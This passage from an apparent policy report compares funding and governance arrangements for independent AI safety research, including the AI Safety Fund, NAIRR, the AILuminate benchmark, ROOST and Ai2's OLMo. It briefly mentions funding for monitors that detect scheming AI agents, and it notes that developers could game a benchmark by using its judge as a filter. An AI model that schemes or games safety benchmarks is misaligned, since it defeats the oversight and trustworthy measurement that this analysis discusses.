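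Supporters of open weights can reply that outsiders' independence matters as well as the number of flaws. Outsiders who study a closed model usually depend on the developer's permission, as did the reviewers who saw OpenAI's unpublished work on gpt-oss. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can test it and publish the results without the developer's approval. This is probably the strongest point that the programs' record supports, since researchers used Google's and Meta's free tools to publish criticism that neither company could have stopped.

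Researchers' freedom to publish comes from the weights and the licence, and a sponsor adds to it only by making studies cheaper. A lawmaker who values this freedom has a reason to permit open releases even by companies that sponsor nothing. For the same reason, a company's decision to run a contest should not count for much when officials judge whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

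Meta also argues in its 2024 filing that if someone steals a closed model's weights, outsiders will have had no chance to study them, and only the developer will know enough to limit the damage. This is a reasonable argument for letting outsiders examine closed models more deeply, but a less convincing one for publishing the weights, because that would give every potential thief a copy.

Developers also have options between public release and complete secrecy, and Meta's filing describes two that the company had already used. Meta gave only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, a model that generates speech and other sounds, because people might use it to imitate someone's voice. It also released the first Llama model to researchers before offering a later version for commercial use. The NTIA likewise described staged releases, in which developers widen access gradually so that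 problems have time to appear. These arrangements let outsiders report a serious flaw while the developer can still withhold the weights, but the developer usually chooses the outsiders.

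## Which arrangements give outsiders more control?

Several organisations now make decisions that a developer would make in its own sponsored program. The AI Safety Fund pools money from rival companies, and the US government's National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) supplies computing power. MLCommons, the industry consortium whose hazard list Llama Guard uses, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The nonprofit ROOST maintains free safety tools. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its OLMo models with their training data and code.

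| | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who judges | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropists | The fund sets themes, applicants propose projects | The fund's evaluators select projects | Reviewers, for some dangerous findings |
| NAIRR | Government, with company contributions | Researchers | The program allots computing, other scientists judge results | No known veto |
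| AILuminate | MLCommons and its supporters | An open working group | A secret group of AI models, checked by people | MLCommons, for official grades |
| ROOST | Technology companies and foundations | Staff, board and a technical committee | Anyone who uses the tools | ROOST, for its own studies only |
| OLMo | Philanthropists, government and NVIDIA | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody |

### Pooled industry money

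The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The four companies and several philanthropic donors gave it more than $10 million. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024) describes an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grant-making experience.

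The AI Safety Fund's terms were looser than those of most company grants. Its *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity projects, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for up to a year's work. Applicants could choose one of the example topics or propose another in the same field, and the fund promised that criticism of its funders would not rule out a proposal. One suggested topic was making the safeguards of open-weight models hard to remove, which OpenAI's contest did not cover.

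In December 2025 the fund named 11 recipients from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They shared over $5 million, an average of about $455,000 each. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents.

But pooled funding also influences what researchers study. The fund required projects to concern "frontier" models or related tools, and the Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A study of Gemma 2 2B alone would probably not qualify, though this kind of work exposed many weaknesses in sparse autoencoders.

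The fund has also moved closer to its sponsors. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. A notice on the AI Safety Fund site presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection may help recipients reach company staff, but the takeover removes the main barrier between the companies and the choice of projects. The Forum was still active in late 2026, but the fund does not appear to have announced another round. The fund's remaining money is for "narrowly-scoped" projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

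The fund's results include SecureBio's 322-question test of whether AI models can help with practical problems in virology. Another group wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but in June 2025 their release was awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a stricter rule for a separate laboratory study funded by the Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts will decide whether and when to release the results. This keeps the companies from suppressing an embarrassing result on their own, but it also means the researchers need the board's approval to publish.

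### Public computing

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and other resources in its first two and a half years. A team with general computing time can switch from Llama to Qwen, and a public agency gains nothing if the team prefers one company's model.

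The program is still operating. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced an award of $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations center. The money will make the resources easier to use, but GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that it does not pay for research or new hardware. Companies still supply some of the resources, so researchers who use those depend indirectly on industry. Congress had not authorised a full-scale version of the program when NSF announced the award competition in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

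Safety researchers must share NAIRR with people in fields such as medicine and fusion energy. The figure of 900 covers all these fields, so it doesn't show how many teams examined an AI model for flaws. Computing time also doesn't give researchers access to a developer's staff or unpublished test results.

### How AILuminate took decisions away from developers

Meta made all the main decisions about CyberSecEval, from the choice of risks to the scoring. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons divided the same decisions among other people for the first full version of its benchmark.

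1. A working group open to anyone agreed on 12 hazards by consensus, from violent crime to bad legal advice.
2. MLCommons considered more than 25 possible suppliers of prompts, asked six for full proposals and hired three. Six members scored the proposals, and another member who gave no scores managed the process.
3. Two outside companies provided people to label sample answers. Three people labelled each answer, and the majority decided whether it broke the rules.
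4. MLCommons used these labels to prepare a group of AI models that judge answers together. It considered Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma as members, but did not want a single developer's classifier to decide.
5. A fixed formula turns the share of unsafe answers into a grade.

Developers still had some influence, since employees of Meta, Google and NVIDIA helped write the paper and one of the three chairs worked for Google. But Meta could not have made its own classifier's judgments final without persuading people from competing companies and universities.

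MLCommons keeps the judge's exact design secret so that developers can't use it as a filter to get a perfect score. Code Shield makes that possible on CyberSecEval's insecure-code test. MLCommons also hides the 12,000 official prompts and publishes only a tenth of a separate set of 12,000 practice prompts, although developers can request the rest.

Keeping AILuminate's official prompts secret makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders cannot search them for faulty items as Project Zero did with CyberSecEval. MLCommons' *Resources* points to a reliability analysis by UL Research Institutes. The analysis is a useful check, though one of the benchmark's authors also works at UL Research Institutes.

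The grading formula has a different weakness. It divides a system's share of unsafe answers by that of a reference. MLCommons sets the reference by taking the worse score of the two safest small open models it can find. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts and the system under test does so for 7%, the ratio is 3.5.

Ratio: 7% / 2% = 3.5, which earns "Poor"

If the reference were less safe and scored 4%, the same system would do better.

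Ratio: 7% / 4% = 1.75, which earns "Fair"

Only the "Excellent" grade has an absolute limit, which is 0.1% unsafe answers. The formula guarantees that at least two small open models earn "Good" or better, however unsafe such models are in general. Meta's practice of comparing Llama with models already available had the same defect. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the judge often marks safe answers as unsafe, and that the margin of error can span several grades.

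MLCommons does not appear to publish a separate budget for AILuminate. In 2026 it was still asking for money and volunteers, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Developers are also free to ignore a benchmark they do not control. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers publish scores for their models' abilities, but few publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

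### Shared care of safety tools

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) began in February 2025 with money from Google, OpenAI, Roblox, Discord and several foundations. François's *Launching ROOST* gives its initial funding as $28 million. Particle.news' *Tech Leaders Launch ROOST to Revolutionize Online Safety with Open-Source Tools* reports that the money was for four years, or about $7 million a year.

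ROOST has turned three companies' private products into open-source projects. One of its tools, Osprey, helps online platforms investigate abuse and, according to ROOST, processes more than 50 million events a day. A collection called the Model Community includes safety classifiers from Mistral, Roblox and several smaller developers. ROOST also worked with OpenAI for months on gpt-oss-safeguard before its release.

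When ROOST maintains a tool, people outside the company that created it can accept corrections into the official version, which they can't do with Purple Llama. In *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, François introduces the seven members of ROOST's first board. They included one Google manager and one former Google vice president, but also the president of Mozilla and Taiwan's first digital minister.

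This works better for ordinary software than for AI models. ROOST can help people use gpt-oss-safeguard, but OpenAI chose the model's training data, and outsiders cannot rebuild the model without it. Most of ROOST's work concerns content on platforms, so it does little to find flaws in a model like Gemma. ROOST does study some known harms. In November 2026, for example, it began researching how accurately tools detect child sexual abuse material.

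### Fully open models

OLMo's training data is public, unlike Gemma's, so researchers can search it. In April 2025, Ai2, which also invited hackers to test OLMo at DEF CON, released OlmoTrace. This tool shows which training documents contain text that matches a model's answer (Ai2, 2025). A match does not prove that the model learned the answer from that document, but it gives researchers a hypothesis to test.

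Outsiders have used this openness to study problems that affect the whole field. Critics of Llama 4 could not search its training data for benchmark answers, but a team at Arb Research and several universities had access to OLMo 3's data and to copies of the model saved during training. The team used them to show that paraphrased benchmark questions in training data can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) also lists studies of bias in clinical uses and of whether models can identify how recent their information is.

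On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released five small models with 1,707 saved copies from different stages of training. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on eight processors, and training the largest takes about a week on 128.

Smallest: 8 × 24 = 192 processor-hours

Largest: 128 × 168 = 21,504 processor-hours

At the $4 an hour assumed earlier, that comes to about $770 and $86,000, though Ai2 used newer processors, which probably cost more. A university group with a $10,000 award could therefore train the smallest model several times, leaving out different material each time. Such experiments could help explain why filtering dangerous knowledge works for some models and not others, although results from a 275-million-parameter model might not hold for a much larger one.

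Full openness is expensive to provide. In 2025, NSF and NVIDIA committed $152 million to Ai2's open models and computing, including $77 million from NVIDIA (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Even so, at least ten people left Ai2 for Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" (GeekWire, *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*).

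Ai2's main philanthropic funder is also replacing an overall annual budget with grants for particular proposals. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports that people familiar with the change expect it to favour practical applications over open language models. Other company money is already given for specific subjects. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn one of Google's weather models into an open climate tool.

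Studying OLMo also cannot replace scrutiny of the models that companies release. A flaw in OLMo may suggest where to look for flaws in Llama, but somebody still has to test Llama.

### Small changes to a sponsored program

A developer could adopt parts of these arrangements without giving up its program. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, offered thirty grants for research on whether its model gives dangerous medical advice. If it set aside ten of them for any safety question, a researcher could propose to study fraudulent emails, but Larkfield's staff could still give all ten grants to less awkward projects. If an outside panel chose the ten, the email study would have a fair chance. If the credits also worked on other companies' models, the researcher could find out whether Larkfield's model was unusually bad. These changes would cost Larkfield no more than the original thirty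 grants.

| Change | Decision that moves to outsiders | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside selection panel | Which studies begin | Partly. Meridian ran the AI Safety Fund until 2025, and outsiders held four of seven seats on OpenAI's contest jury |
| Open topic category | The question | Yes. OpenAI's contest accepted flaws outside its list |
| Support for work on competing models | The model | Yes. Meta's evaluation grants allowed other permissively licensed models |
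| Promise to publish all valid findings | What the public learns | Partly. Meta required its evaluation grant recipients to publish, but no developer appears to have promised this for a contest |

The selection panel would probably give outsiders the most control, because letting researchers choose their own topics gives them little if the sponsor's staff can reject every unexpected proposal. It matters who appoints the panel, since a company could choose friendly members. The AI Safety Fund's history also suggests having the sponsor name a second independent administrator in advance, so that control does not return to the companies if the first one closes.

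A promise to publish would add little to grants for work on open weights, because recipients can usually publish anyway. It would add much more to a contest like OpenAI's, where the public mostly knows about the findings that teams chose to publicise. The sponsor could release every finding the judges confirmed, along with its response. An outside board could delay the release of dangerous details, as in the Forum's laboratory study, but with a fixed deadline for each decision.

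Providing tools for competing models is the hardest change for a developer to accept, because it is expensive and helps a rival. NVIDIA has come close by paying for Ai2's models, which compete with its own, but NVIDIA also sells processors to people who use either company's models. Google has no such reason to build a Gemma Scope for Qwen. It would be cheaper for Google to publish the software it used to train Gemma Scope and offer computing credits to people who want to make similar tools for other models.
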